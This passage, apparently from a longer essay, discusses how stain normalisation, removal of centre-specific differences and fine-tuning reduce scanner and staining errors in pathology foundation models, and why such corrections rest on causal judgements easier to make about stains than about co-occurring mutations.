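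Kömen and colleagues made the slides' colours more alike and removed differences between centres from the models' representations. Even together, these corrections reduced the errors without eliminating them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead retrains ten foundation models and measures their robustness on a benchmark of 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres. None of these corrections requires a full causal graph, but they all rely on the causal judgement that stains and scanners change the image without changing the disease. That kind of judgement is much easier to make about a stain than about two mutations that occur in the same tumour.
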